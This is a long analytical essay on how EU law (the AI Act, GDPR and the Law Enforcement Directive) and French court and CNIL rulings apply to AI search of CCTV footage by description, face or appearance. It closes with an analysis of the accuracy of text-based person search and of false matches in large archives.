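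The amount of footage also matters. Four cameras near a robbery, for three hours each, give 12 hours of footage, which is clearly a closed set. The 30-day archive from 500 cameras holds 360,000 hours. Hardly any of it has a link to the robbery, and it isn't closed, because the cameras keep adding to it. Most real searches would fall between these two. Police might want footage from the 40 cameras along an escape route, or from the same street over the previous two weeks in case the robber had scouted it, and a "direct link" could be read broadly enough to cover both.

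An officer who limits a search of the city's index to the right street and the right three hours has in effect gathered the same 12 hours of footage. It would be strange to deny her the exception only because the footage was already in an index. But she can search everything else in the index by removing the time filter, which takes one click. The exception suits a program into which police load the files of a single case, but it gives little protection to a vendor who sells a standing index of everyone.

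### Three bans that touch footage

The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine prohibited practices, and three of them bear on cameras.

Article 5(1)(e) bans AI systems that create or expand facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet or CCTV footage. An index that cuts out the face of every passer-by and stores a template of it comes close to this. The Act does not define scraping, and the city would argue that it means collecting images from elsewhere, while the city is only processing its own recordings. That argument is reasonable if the city deletes the index with the footage after 30 days, but much weaker if police copy the faces into a permanent gallery. An index without face templates is not a facial recognition database, so the ban does not cover search by clothing. Unlike the ban on live identification, the scraping ban applies to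 private companies as well as the police.

Article 5(1)(g) bans software that sorts individuals by their biometric data to work out their race, politics, religion or philosophy, union membership, sex life or sexual orientation. Categorisation can rely on physical characteristics such as skin colour, so a residents' association that set up Stanley's example, an alert for a Black man entering a neighbourhood, could be breaking the law. The ban restricts police less, because it exempts the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets and the categorising of biometric data in law enforcement. It does not cover the placard search, for the same reason that the search is not high-risk.

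Article 5(1)(h) bans police from using remote biometric identification (RBI) in real time in publicly accessible places. It has three exceptions: searching for missing people and victims of certain crimes, preventing imminent threats to life or terrorist attacks, and finding suspects in serious offences listed in the Act. The Act counts short delays as real time so that nobody can avoid the ban by waiting briefly. A search of footage from a minute ago might therefore count as real time, but a search of yesterday's footage does not.

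Suppose an officer wants an alert when a suspected shoplifter next appears on any live camera. She breaks the ban if she uploads his face, because shoplifting is not on the list. Under the Commission's reading, she is free to type "man in a red jacket with a grey rucksack" instead, which may work about as well for an afternoon.

### Approval for searches of recordings

Article 26(10) governs RBI on recordings, which the Act calls "post-remote" identification. Police who use it to search for a particular suspect or convicted person need authorisation from a judge, or from an administrative authority whose decisions are binding and open to judicial review. They can apply up to 48 hours after starting. If the judge or authority refuses, the police must stop at once and delete the results, though they may keep lawfully obtained footage.

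No list of serious crimes applies here, so police could seek approval for a search over a stolen bicycle. They must still show that the search is strictly necessary to investigate a specific offence. According to the European Commission, this means considering whom the search covers, for how long and over what area, and whether a less intrusive method would find the person. This is essentially the necessity question of the proportionality test, and someone outside the investigation reviews it for each search.

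Approval is unnecessary for the "initial identification" of a potential suspect based on objective facts directly linked to the offence. According to the Commission, police are making an initial identification when they ask who a person is, and conducting a targeted search when they ask where he is. Its examples make this distinction less clear. In one, police take a kidnapper's face from a witness's video and look for him on other cameras along his likely escape route, which the Commission calls a targeted search. In another, an airport searches its cameras for somebody whose picture police found on social media. The Commission counts this as initial identification, although the airport is looking for "the presence (the location)" of the person. Only further searches for him after a match would need approval.

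The airport example would leave the rule with almost no effect if courts applied it to an index. A detective who uploads a robber's face to the city's system may get 40 sightings over 30 days from a single query. If the first search needs no approval, she has a record of his movements before she has to seek any, and she may never need a second search. The kidnapping example fits much better with the purpose of the rule, which is to have somebody check a search that reconstructs a person's movements.

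The approval requirement also does not cover searches for missing people, victims or witnesses. A separate rule, which covers all police use of RBI on recordings, forbids untargeted searches with no link to a crime, a threat of one or a specific missing person. The Commission's example is police scanning the faces of everyone in a square after a demonstration, with no suspect in mind. The rule would not stop officers from using a placard search to find marchers, but it would stop them from running all the marchers' faces through a police database.

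Some of the smaller duties in Article 26(10) would help people who never learn that police searched for them, but these duties do not apply when the software compares only coats. Where they apply, police must record each use in the case file and report annually to the market surveillance and data protection authorities. Police also may not take a decision with adverse legal effects on someone based solely on the software's output.

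### Profiling and national security

An AI system can be high-risk under the Act even if it doesn't use biometrics. Point 6 of Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, covers five uses in law enforcement: assessing someone's risk of becoming a victim, using polygraphs and similar tools, evaluating the reliability of evidence, assessing the risk that someone will offend, and profiling people while detecting, investigating or prosecuting crimes. The last could apply to video search regardless of which features the software compares.

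EU law defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates aspects of a person, including behaviour, location and movements. In its general explanation of the term, the Commission requires some prediction, assessment or judgement, so sorting people by age, sex or height is not necessarily profiling. A list of places where a grey coat appeared would probably not be profiling. It would be different if the software reported that the wearer leaves home at 7:40 on weekdays and meets the same man on Thursdays. Systems with a second model that answers in sentences, like *ForeSea*, are moving towards such reports.

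This is also the best argument for including the placard search. Police who compile a list of a movement's supporters are judging what each of them believes. The Commission says that whether a classification amounts to profiling can depend on its purpose. A vendor would answer that it sells a tool for finding objects and that the police make the judgement themselves.

Article 2(3) excludes AI systems that states use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so none of these rules applies to them. The Act would therefore not cover the intelligence services in the Financial Times's account, even if they worked for an EU member state. Because the exclusion requires exclusive use, police searches remain covered if the police share a city's index with a security service. The Commission adds that the rules on recordings can apply to intelligence operations that serve law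 enforcement. The European Convention on Human Rights has no equivalent exclusion, so the Strasbourg court could still examine what the service did.

### The five queries under the Act

The Act classifies the search software as a system, even though police choose the individual queries. Under most of Annex III, the classification depends on the purpose intended by the "provider", usually the company that develops the system. Instructions and advertising are evidence of that purpose, so a sales page promoting searches for people with a limp would count towards classifying the system as high-risk. If the vendor never mentions health and a police force uses the text box for such searches anyway, the force may take on the provider's duties, because Article 25 applies them to anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk.

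Many products combine several kinds of search. The European Commission treats components that work together for a high-risk purpose as one system, so a vendor that builds face search and clothing search into the same tool will probably have to test and document the whole tool, except for any truly separable functions. An officer could still search it for "white van with a ladder" without approval, because Article 26(10) requires approval only when police use the tool for remote biometric identification.

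With those qualifications, the Commission's draft leads to roughly this result:

| Query | Does it use biometric data? | Nearest category | High-risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White van with a ladder | No | None | No |
| Red jacket and rucksack | Not if the software compares only clothes | None | No |
| Man with a limp | Yes, gait | Biometric categorisation by health | Probably, if the vendor intends such searches |
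| People with protest placards | No | Profiling, if police use it to judge marchers' views | Probably not |
| "Find this person again" | Yes for faces, disputed for whole bodies | RBI | Yes for faces, unclear for whole bodies |

The Act, as the Commission reads it, treats the placard search much like the van search, and so does the Home Office's object recognition class. This is because both schemes sort searches by the kind of data the software processes rather than by what the results reveal.

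### The case for a narrow reading and for a broad one

The wording of the Act favours a narrow reading. Remote biometric identification (RBI) requires biometric data and a purpose of establishing identity, and a search for red jackets involves neither. The Commission points out that Annex III is an exhaustive list, and the Act contains a procedure for adding to it. If search by clothing turns out to be dangerous, the proper remedy is to add it through that procedure. Vendors also have to classify their software before they sell it, and they can apply a rule about clothes more easily than one about how intrusive a customer's searches might become.

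In practice, too, a railway company that wants to find lost children by their coats might not buy the software if all the high-risk duties applied, even though the Act would let the company use it.

Supporters of a broad reading can cite the European Commission's *Recital 17* page, which defines remote biometric identification (RBI) "functionally", whatever the technology, processes or types of biometric data involved. Legislators also chose a definition of biometric data that does not require uniqueness. The Commission justifies the high-risk status of RBI partly by the feeling of being watched and the chilling effect on free expression and assembly. Someone police follow for a month by her coat and build has as much reason to feel watched as someone they follow by her face. The narrow reading also gives police a reason to prefer search by description, because it would have fewer safeguards.

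Recital 17 applies whatever type of biometric data is used, but it still requires biometric data, and a recital cannot widen the article it explains. A court is therefore unlikely to treat a typed search for a jacket as remote biometric identification (RBI), and it would be right not to. The case for treating re-identification from a still image as RBI is much stronger. The Commission has already accepted that identity need not mean a name, that a camera system can be a reference database and that one photograph can be enough. The remaining factual question is whether the software matches bodies as well as clothes. The company that trained it is in the best position to answer, so it seems fair to make the company prove that the software does not match bodies.

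### When the rules apply

The bans have applied since 2 February 2025. The high-risk rules for Annex III, including Article 26(10), were due to follow on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July and postponed them to 2 December 2027. Legislators gave late technical standards as one reason for the delay. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline from its research service, shows that only one of the standards had appeared by October 2026, when the service updated it.

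The guidelines were also late. The Commission had until 2 February 2026 to issue them, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, and published only a draft in May. Businesses could suggest changes until 23 July, according to Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026). The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that the Commission planned to adopt the final text by the end of the year. It had not done so by early December, so the draft's examples of the red scarf, the body outline and the airport could still change.

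The high-risk rules apply to a system that was on the market or in service before 2 December 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A police force that installs face search for recordings in 2027 might therefore run it for almost three years before the Act requires approval for any search. A shopping centre that installs the same software has no final deadline, so it could avoid the high-risk duties for as long as the design stays much the same. Replacing a menu of preset filters with a text box might well count as a significant change.

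## What EU data protection law requires of these searches

A search for a red jacket may not trigger the AI Act's high-risk duties, but data protection law still applies. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers searches by shops, railway companies, landlords, and public bodies when they are not fighting crime. The Law Enforcement Directive, which each member state must write into national law, covers searches by police and other authorities to prevent, investigate or prosecute crime.

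Both laws apply to personal data, which means information about anyone who could be identified, directly or indirectly, even if nobody knows their name. The main guidance on cameras comes from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where the national regulators sit. According to the EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2019 on processing of personal data through video devices* (2020), a camera collects personal data on everyone in its view who could be recognised by their looks or other details, even without biometric software. Pictures taken from so high up that nobody could link them to a particular person fall outside the GDPR.

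EU data protection law counts storing, structuring, consulting and comparing data as "processing", as well as recording it, so an operator has to justify a search even if the recording was lawful. This is much closer to the German judges' approach than to the American judges'.

In a case it lost in January 2025, the town of Moirans argued that it was not processing personal data with the video-search software BriefCam, because face recognition required a separate licence and it had not activated two of the three modules. The Tribunal administratif de Grenoble (2025) examined the remaining module, which let staff filter people by sex, size, clothing and colour, pick out others of "similar appearance", follow somebody from camera to camera, and adjust how close a match had to be. The judges held that using this module was processing distinct from collecting and recording the images.

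### What a shopping centre has to show

A shopping centre has to decide what its recordings are for before it searches them. The EDPB wants a written purpose for every camera and considers "for your safety" too vague. If the purpose is to deal with thefts, guards may search the footage for a thief, but a manager who searches it for "employee looking at phone" is using it for a new purpose. The GDPR allows that only if the new purpose is compatible with the original one, or if consent or a specific law covers it.

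A private operator also needs a legal ground. Most rely on legitimate interest under the GDPR, and the test for it comes close to the four proportionality questions. The interest has to be real, so the centre should be able to point to past thefts there or nearby, not just national crime figures. It has to consider whether better locks, lighting or guards would be enough. Then it has to weigh its interest against those of the people filmed. The EDPB's factors include how many people there are, how large an area the cameras cover, what the images reveal and how the operator analyses them. A centre that adds search software to its old cameras therefore has to weigh these interests again.

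Data minimisation, the rule that an operator may use only the data it needs, mainly affects the index. Suppose a thief in a red jacket leaves a phone shop at three in the afternoon. The centre could wait until after the theft and index only the footage from around that time. At Stanley's estimate of 10 cents per hour of video, indexing 64 hours would cost 6.40 dollars, so saving money does not justify indexing everybody in advance. Speed might justify it if guards are looking for a lost child, but a centre that gives this reason would have to explain why its index also covers the previous three weeks.

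The EDPB says that "black box" systems, which delete footage automatically and which staff open only after an incident, may intrude less than a guard who constantly watches a screen. Search software can fit that model if it analyses footage only after an incident. A standing index fits it badly, because the software has already analysed every shopper by the time an incident occurs.

Storage limits also apply. In France, guidance for local authorities from the data protection authority, the CNIL (2024), in principle limits storage of footage to one month. An operator could not avoid such a limit by deleting the video and keeping the embeddings, because the embeddings would still be personal data. A new photograph of the woman in the red jacket might match her old embedding and show where she was in March.

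People's reasonable expectations also count, and an operator cannot lower them by putting up a sign. In the EDPB's view, a customer may expect cameras in a bank, while people in parks, cinemas and restaurants can expect to be free of them. This approach partly avoids the weakness in the Strasbourg court's reasoning in *Perry*, where protection can shrink as people get used to surveillance. Some of that weakness remains because habits can still change what an outsider would find reasonable.

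Before monitoring a public place on a large scale, an operator must complete an impact assessment, a written study of necessity, proportionality and risk. If serious risks remain, the operator must consult the regulator.

Anyone may ask an operator for a copy of their data, and search software makes such requests harder to refuse. Until now, operators could often reply that they had no way to find one person among thousands, so the EDPB expects a visitor to a shopping centre with 30,000 customers a day to give the time of their visit to within about an hour. A centre with search software can hardly claim that it has no way to find the visitor, but it would have to search everyone else's data to do so.

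The centre needs a separate justification to pass footage to the police. It can rely on a legal duty when police request the recording under national law. When it acts on its own initiative, it usually needs a reasonable suspicion that someone has committed a crime. The Directive covers what officers then do with the footage.

### What police need

Under Article 8 of the Directive, police processing must be necessary for a police task and have a basis in law, so police cannot rely on a legitimate interest. Some of their other duties are looser than a shop's. A shop may use only data necessary for its purpose, while police need only avoid using "excessive" data. Police may also reuse data for another crime-fighting purpose if the law allows it and the reuse is necessary and proportionate.

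Article 6 requires police to distinguish, as far as possible, between suspects, convicted people, victims and others, which they cannot do for an index of unnamed passers-by. Article 25 requires automated police systems to keep logs showing the date, time and justification of every consultation, so the Directive already presupposes that each query has a reason.

The requirement of a legal basis has had the most practical effect, above all in France. In 2022 the CNIL took the position that cameras with AI differ too much from ordinary CCTV to come under the same rules (Conerardy and Estanol, *Intelligence artificielle et vidéosurveillance entre controverses et défis juridiques*, 2024). According to the CNIL's *Synthèse des références juridiques applicables* (2024), the most intrusive uses, particularly for policing, therefore need a specific Act of Parliament. Without one, a town may not even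 run software on its street cameras to detect fly-tipping.

Less intrusive uses must usually be authorised by a legal text too, because the GDPR lets people object to the use of their data and a street camera cannot exclude those who have objected. The main exception is for anonymous statistics. For example, a metro operator may count passengers to show which carriages are emptiest, as long as it keeps no images and does not use the system to make immediate decisions.

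Shops face the same difficulty. A rapporteur in France's National Assembly rewrote a bill that would let shopkeepers use such software against theft, adding safeguards from the 2023 Olympics law.

### What French inspectors found

In November 2023 the investigative outlet Disclose reported that French police had used BriefCam since 2015. *Usage de logiciels d'analyse vidéo par les services de la police*, a government report by Cornet and Baudry (2024), repeats the allegation that officers actively used face recognition without oversight or a judicial request. The CNIL inspected the interior ministry and found one use of face recognition, as well as years of searches for which the ministry had not done the paperwork.

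French law already had rules for software that cross-checks evidence in criminal investigations. Only investigating officers may use it, a magistrate must approve its use in each case, and the police must send the CNIL a declaration of compliance and an impact assessment beforehand. The CNIL accepts that software for searching recorded footage can come under these rules, but the ministry did not reach that conclusion until 2023. According to the CNIL's *Décision MED-2024-150 du 15 novembre 2024* (2024), the national police filed their declaration in December 2023, eight years after they first used the software. The CNIL thought officers had probably not followed the other rules either, including the need for a magistrate's approval. It added that police must assess the impact even if they call the project a test.

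The interior ministry told the Assemblée nationale that the gendarmerie, the military police force, stopped using BriefCam three days after the Disclose report and later uninstalled it. French law does not let the CNIL fine the state, so the CNIL reprimanded the ministry and gave it formal notice to submit the missing documents and to remove or restrict the face recognition function.

The CNIL also inspected eight towns and put six on notice. Its *Utilisation de BriefCam et d’autres logiciels d’analyse vidéo par l’État* (2024) describes three uses of video analysis software. Some towns produced traffic statistics, which is lawful if they inform the public. Some searched recordings at investigators' request, which is lawful if the search is necessary for the request. Others used the software to detect offences or unusual gatherings, which the law in principle forbids. Municipal police may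 not search footage for a suspect on their own initiative, because they have no power to conduct criminal investigations.

### Court rulings on French towns

BriefCam spread through many French towns in secret, according to La Quadrature du Net's *Justice finally finds Briefcam unlawful* (2025). The group was a claimant in the Moirans case, so it is not a neutral source, but the history of that case supports its account. The town installed the software without any formal decision and was using it in 2019. A resident learned of the software by requesting official documents and sued in August 2021. The judgment came almost three and a half years later.

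Moirans used BriefCam on recordings from 38 cameras, mainly to deal with fly-tipping and damaged street furniture and to read number plates. The judges did not object to these aims, but they found that the town had never defined a purpose for the software, had set no limits on the types of data, the area or the duration, and had not informed the public. The prefect's permit for the cameras did not cover automated analysis. The judges reasoned that software that greatly increases the amount and precision of the information in a recording needs its own safeguards. The court ordered the town to stop at once but refused the daily penalty the claimants had requested.

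The most important French ruling concerns a much more harmless search, in which Nice wanted software to detect cars parked illegally outside schools and alert the municipal police. In January 2026 the Conseil d'État (2026), France's highest administrative court, held that a law allowing street cameras does not implicitly allow "systematic and automated analysis" of the images. Nice pointed out that its system was not high-risk under the AI Act, but the judges said this made no difference. A vendor may therefore be unable to sell a product to a French town even if the AI Act's duties do not apply to it.

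The Nice software worked in real time, so the ruling does not affect the rules on criminal investigations. With a magistrate's approval, a detective may still load the recordings from one case into a program. A city that continuously indexes all its footage in case somebody needs it is in a weaker legal position, because building the index is systematic, automated analysis. The judges found no law that allows a city to carry out such analysis.

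Usefulness alone does not make a search lawful. A French court held that a town could not consider AI analysis of street sounds necessary for exercising the mayor's police powers, according to La Quadrature du Net's *First victory in court against AI-powered audio surveillance*.

These rulings have not stopped towns from experimenting. According to *Vidéosurveillance algorithmique* (Jusquiame, 2026), the municipal police in Toulouse, which has 710 cameras, tested video analysis software from Orasio until 1 February 2026, two days after the Nice ruling. An Orasio co-founder had said in 2025 that the company was technically ready to use a photograph to find a person on live street cameras if the law ever allowed it.

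In 2021 the Spanish data protection authority fined the supermarket chain Mercadona about 2.5 million euros for scanning shoppers' faces to find people whom courts had banned from its shops. In January 2024 the Italian data protection authority fined the city of Trento 50,000 euros over research projects that used AI to analyse street video and sound. It found that the city lacked a proper legal basis and had not anonymised the recordings well enough. Neither case involved free-text search, but Trento, like the French towns, built its system before it had a law to support it.

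### Searches that reveal politics or health

Both EU laws give extra protection to data about sensitive matters such as political opinions, religion and health. Article 9 of the GDPR forbids using such data unless an exception applies. Article 10 of the Directive allows police to use them only where "strictly necessary" and with safeguards. The use must also be authorised by law, protect somebody's vital interests, or involve data that the person has manifestly made public.

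The Court of Justice widened this protection in August 2022, in a Lithuanian case (C-184/20). An anti-corruption law required officials to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published the declarations online, including the names of spouses and partners. A partner's name is not in itself sensitive, but a reader can usually infer the official's sexual orientation from it. The court held that data that reveal a sensitive trait indirectly, through comparison or deduction, have the same protection as data that state it outright.

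On that reasoning, a picture of a woman with a protest placard is data about her political opinions. The EDPB had taken a similar view in 2020, when it gave images of identifiable people at a strike as an example of sensitive data. The board also considers it unlawful for an employer to use footage of a demonstration to identify strikers. The placard search therefore falls into the most protected group under EU data protection law.

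Street cameras constantly record headscarves, wheelchairs and people walking into churches. If courts applied the ruling to all such footage, it would be sensitive data and hardly any town could run a camera. The EDPB avoids this by asking whether the operator processes the footage to deduce something sensitive, so a picture of a man in a wheelchair is not automatically health data. This seems the best way to reconcile the guidance with the later ruling. Searching footage of a march for placards goes further than recording whatever passes the camera, because the search selects people by what reveals their politics.

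The officer's purpose may matter less. In a 2023 ruling on Meta's collection of user data, the Court of Justice held that the GDPR's ban on processing sensitive data applies whether or not the company wants that data, and even if the data is wrong. If the same goes for police, a search of protest footage for "yellow vest" must be strictly necessary even when the officer is looking for only one attacker. That would avoid much of the difficulty of a ban that depends on the officer's intent. She could still pass the test by limiting the search to the street and the minutes of the attack, but someone has to notice that a yellow vest can be a political symbol on one street and ordinary workwear on another.

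Under the Directive, police must show that a search is strictly necessary even when the people filmed have manifestly made their opinions public. Publicity only replaces the need for a specific law. Police might argue that marchers make their opinions public by waving placards for people to see. The EDPB rejects this argument for people who merely walk into a camera's view, but it is stronger for someone who holds up a slogan. A search that lists everyone at a peaceful march, with no suspect, would almost certainly fail the strict necessity test.

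Footage of someone limping is probably not health data in itself, by the EDPB's reasoning about the wheelchair. Searching for people by their limp comes much closer to using health data, and a cautious police force would treat it as such.

### Recognising the same stranger twice

Article 4(14) of the GDPR defines biometric data as the result of technical processing of physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics that allows or confirms a person's unique identification, and the Directive uses the same definition. Biometric data count as sensitive, and fall under stricter rules, only when an operator uses them to identify somebody uniquely. Software that sorts shoppers by age and sex doesn't meet this condition. The AI Act's definition is wider because it doesn't require that the data allow or confirm unique identification.

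Article 10 of the Directive governs what police must show once data meet the definition. In a Bulgarian case in 2023, the Court of Justice held that strict necessity requires a particularly rigorous check. Police could not systematically take fingerprints, photographs and DNA from everyone accused of an intentional crime without showing in each case why they needed them. Storing a face template of every passer-by would be hard to defend under that standard, since most passers-by are not accused of anything.

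A system can uniquely identify people without knowing their names. The EDPB gives the example of a shopping centre that stores templates of customers' faces so that it can recognise them later and show them tailored advertisements on billboards. The EDPB counts this as unique identification from the start because the system is meant to detect the same individual again. In most cases the centre would need the explicit consent of everyone the cameras scan, including people whose templates it deletes immediately. A hotel that wants an alert when a consenting VIP arrives also needs consent from all the other guests. These requirements practically prevent private operators from using faces to find the same person again.

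Software that compares clothes falls outside the rule, because clothing is not a bodily characteristic. The status of whole-body comparison is as uncertain here as under the AI Act, and French officials have twice come close to the question without answering it. The Grenoble judges ruled against Moirans on other grounds, so they did not need to decide whether BriefCam's search for similar appearance used biometric data.

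BriefCam's maker had added face recognition in an update that the ministry had not asked for, and gendarmes used it once, during the riots of summer 2023. They told the CNIL's inspectors that it worked more like a search for similar appearance, since it accepted a photograph of someone from behind. The CNIL found other evidence that they had used it to recognise a face and ruled that this was illegal. It could not examine the older appearance function because the gendarmes had uninstalled the equipment two months before the inspection.

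With those open points, the five queries sort roughly as follows:

| Query | Sensitive data? | Shopping centre | Police |
|---|---|---|---|
| White van with a ladder | No | Legitimate interest, such as a theft from the car park | Necessary for a police task, with a basis in law |
| Red jacket and rucksack | No | Same as for the van | Same as for the van |
| Man with a limp | Probably health | Forbidden without an exception | Strictly necessary |
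| People with protest placards | Political opinions | Forbidden without an exception | Strictly necessary, so hard to justify without a suspect |
| "Find this person again" | Yes for faces, no for clothes, unclear for whole bodies | Usually everyone's explicit consent for faces | Strictly necessary for faces |

### What these duties can do about a text box

Data protection law applies to a search based on what the search does with people's data and what it reveals, so it covers a search for a coat as well as one for a face. This makes it better suited to open-ended queries than a list of technologies.

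Its weak point is that operators usually define purposes and assess risks for a whole system. A police force can write "finding suspects in criminal investigations" as its purpose, which covers thousands of very different queries. Operators cannot foresee in one impact assessment what officers will type, but they can use it to set limits on cameras, hours and kinds of description, as the Grenoble judges expected of Moirans. A regulator could insist on such limits before approving a system, though neither law specifies them.

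Enforcing both laws also depends on someone discovering violations. French police used BriefCam for eight years before journalists exposed it, although they were already required to declare such software to the CNIL when they started.

### Proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to amend the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package that also contained the delay to the AI Act. Loyens & Loeff's *The Digital Omnibus* explains that, under the new test, information would not be personal data for a company that lacks reasonable means of identifying the person. A shopping centre could then argue that it cannot identify the people in its footage. A software vendor would have a stronger argument that it cannot identify anyone from the embeddings on its servers. The argument would be weaker for an operator with good search software, because the software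 gives it better means of finding out who someone is.

Member states did not want this change, and a draft of 20 February 2026 removed it, according to IAPP's *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*. European Digital Rights, a campaign network, welcomed the removal in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reports that a further compromise text of 21 May also left out the new test, and that in June the proposal was still before the Council, where the member states negotiate. The May text could still have a smaller effect on indexes, because it would require the EDPB to publish an opinion on pseudonymised data, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*. That opinion might settle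 how regulators treat stored embeddings.

A change that the Commission dropped before publishing its proposal would have mattered more for the placard search. According to Digital Watch's *The future of EU data protection under the Omnibus Package*, one draft of the package limited sensitive data to information that "directly reveals" a trait. That would have reversed the Lithuanian ruling, and a shopping centre that searched for people with placards could have claimed that it was only looking for objects. The published proposal does contain a new exception for biometric data, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard describes it as covering authentication under the user's sole control, such as unlocking an account with one's own face, so it would not apply to street cameras.

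None of this would directly change the rules for police. The Council of the EU's draft (2026) lists every law the package would amend, and the Law Enforcement Directive is not among them.

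## How accurate the searches are and what errors do to the balance

Under data protection law, shops and police must show that a search is necessary, which is hard to do if the search seldom finds the right person. Accuracy also matters at two stages of the proportionality test. It affects suitability, where a search only has to help, and the final balance, because mistakes lead officers to people who have nothing to do with the crime. Most of the evidence on accuracy comes from academic tests that are far easier than searching a city's archive.

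### Rank-1 accuracy, recall and precision

Rank-1 accuracy is the share of queries for which the top result shows the right person. Recall is the share of all pictures of that person that the search finds. Precision is the share of the results that show that person. If a robber appears ten times in an archive and a search returns 36 pictures, nine of which show him, recall is 90 per cent and precision is 25 per cent.

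Rank-1 accuracy covers only the first result, so researchers also report mean average precision, which is high only when all the pictures of a person come near the top of the list. For each correct picture, they calculate the share of results down to that point that are correct, then average these shares. If a person's only two pictures come first and fourth, the shares are 1/1 and 2/4, and the average is 0.75.

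### Results on three benchmarks

Researchers call the task text-based person search, and they usually test it on three collections of cropped pedestrian pictures with written descriptions: CUHK-PEDES, ICFG-PEDES and RSTPReid. The table compares the rank-1 accuracy of two recent systems, *CONQUER* (2026) and *ROGLE* (2026), with that of IRRA, an older system that researchers often use for comparison. The collection sizes come from *STaG* (2026), and IRRA's ordinary scores come from *Human-centered Interactive Learning via MLLMs for Text-to-Image Person Re-identification* (2025). The last row gives results from *Generative Retrieval for Unsupervised Text-Based Person Search* (Ye, Ji and colleagues, 2026), which compared systems trained on one collection and tested on another.

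| | CUHK-PEDES | ICFG-PEDES | RSTPReid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures in the test | 3,074 | 19,848 | 1,000 |
| People in the test | 1,000 | 1,000 | 200 |
| Words per description | 23 on average | 37 on average | At least 23 |
| *CONQUER* | 77.1% | 67.7% | 68.4% |
| *ROGLE* | 76.9% | 67.0% | 65.2% |
| IRRA | 73.4% | 63.5% | 60.2% |
| IRRA, trained on another collection | 32.2% (ICFG-PEDES) | 42.6% (CUHK-PEDES) | No figure |

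An officer can look at more than one picture, so whether the right person is among the first ten results matters more to her than whether they come first. *Harnessing Weak Pair Uncertainty for Text-based Person Search* (2026) reports that, on the CUHK-PEDES dataset, the right person came first for 77.9 per cent of descriptions and was among the first ten results for 94.6 per cent.

Following somebody through footage is harder than finding them once. The ICFG-PEDES test has about 20 pictures of each person. *CONQUER* usually ranks one of them first, but its mean average precision on this test is only 40.4 per cent, so many of the others must be far down the list. Such a result may be enough to show that the robber was in the street, but not to trace his route.

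The drop in the last row is probably the most important result for police, because they will use the software they buy on footage from streets it was not trained on. IRRA lost more than half its accuracy on CUHK-PEDES. Newer systems lose less, and one designed for unfamiliar data scored 47.7 per cent on CUHK-PEDES and 50.0 per cent on ICFG-PEDES. Broader training also helps. Ye and colleagues trained a model on 3.6 million machine-written descriptions of pictures from outside CUHK-PEDES, and it scored 63 per cent on that collection. The same model scored 27 per cent when trained instead on an earlier collection with machine-written descriptions.

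Commercial software may do better than these academic systems. The Swedish camera maker Axis uses a model tuned on surveillance pictures, with more than 2.5 billion parameters, many times the size of the one in *CONQUER*. But the benchmark descriptions are unusually good because people wrote them while looking at the picture, whereas a witness describes a stranger from memory. Police queries are also much shorter than these descriptions. 404 Media found "heavy-set male with a black and white hat" and "person on skateboard" among searches of Flock cameras.

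Every description in these tests also belongs to somebody in the collection, whereas a real robber may have left by a street without cameras.

### Ten million appearances

The 30-day archive from 500 cameras might hold 10 million recorded appearances, or about 28 for each hour of each camera's footage. Suppose ten of them show the robber with the red jacket and rucksack. The software has a recall of 90 per cent and a false match rate of 0.1 per cent, meaning that it wrongly returns one in every thousand pictures of other people. The results are then:

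- Correct: 10 × 0.9 = 9
- Wrong: 9,999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000

Precision is 9 in 10,009, or about 0.09 per cent, so the officer would have to check about 1,100 results for each picture of the robber. A seller could still truthfully call this software 99.9 per cent accurate, because it sorts 99.9 per cent of the pictures correctly.

The same arithmetic applies to number plates. Hughes (2026) pointed out in *Auto Journalists Harassed By Cops Just A Result Of Flock Cameras* that Flock claims 99 per cent accuracy and scans 20 billion vehicles a month, which would mean 200 million mistakes a month.

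Better software can't remove all the wrong results. Getting them down to nine would take a false match rate of about one in a million, but perhaps one pedestrian in a thousand really is wearing a red jacket and carrying a rucksack. Even perfect software would return all of these people, because they fit the officer's description. Only a more distinctive detail or a smaller batch of footage can reduce their number.

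The same person can also appear in many of the 10,000 wrong results. A woman in a red jacket who walks to and from work past six cameras each way could account for 240 of them over 20 working days. The search then affects fewer strangers than the total suggests, but it has incidentally produced a record of her commute.

### Ranking, time limits and human review

An officer doesn't usually open all 10,000 pictures, because the software puts the closest matches first. This helps less when many strangers match the description better than the robber does. *Web Scale on a Budget* (2026), a paper on image search in very large collections, gives a simple rule based on x, the chance that a random stranger's picture scores higher than the robber's best one. Among N strangers' pictures, about N × x will rank above him, and he comes first with a probability of roughly e^(−Nx).

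Suppose x, the chance that a stranger's picture ranks above the robber's, is one in 100,000. In a benchmark with 3,000 pictures, the expected number of strangers above him, Nx, is 0.03, and he comes first 97 per cent of the time. In an archive of 10 million, Nx is 100, so an officer who stops after 50 results will almost certainly miss him. A benchmark average is also a poor guide to any one search because x differs greatly between queries. It would be tiny for a man in a pirate costume and large for a man in a grey hoodie.

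In tests, accuracy falls as collections grow, though often slowly. According to the literature review in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026), the rank-1 accuracy of face recognition drops by roughly the same amount each time the number of people on file doubles. The study that measured this stopped at 64,000 people. *ILIAS* (2025) tested searches for particular objects among up to 100 million unrelated pictures. Scores fell as the collection grew, and the models' ranking changed considerably, so the best system on a small benchmark may not be the best one for a city.

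*Heterogeneous Vision-Language Ensemble with Disagreement-Aware Reranking for Text-Based Person Anomaly Retrieval* (2026) describes the closest thing to a realistic test of searching for people, a 2026 competition in which systems searched 36,773 pictures for matches to 1,978 descriptions. Most of the pictures were distractors from real surveillance cameras. The example archive is about 270 times as large.

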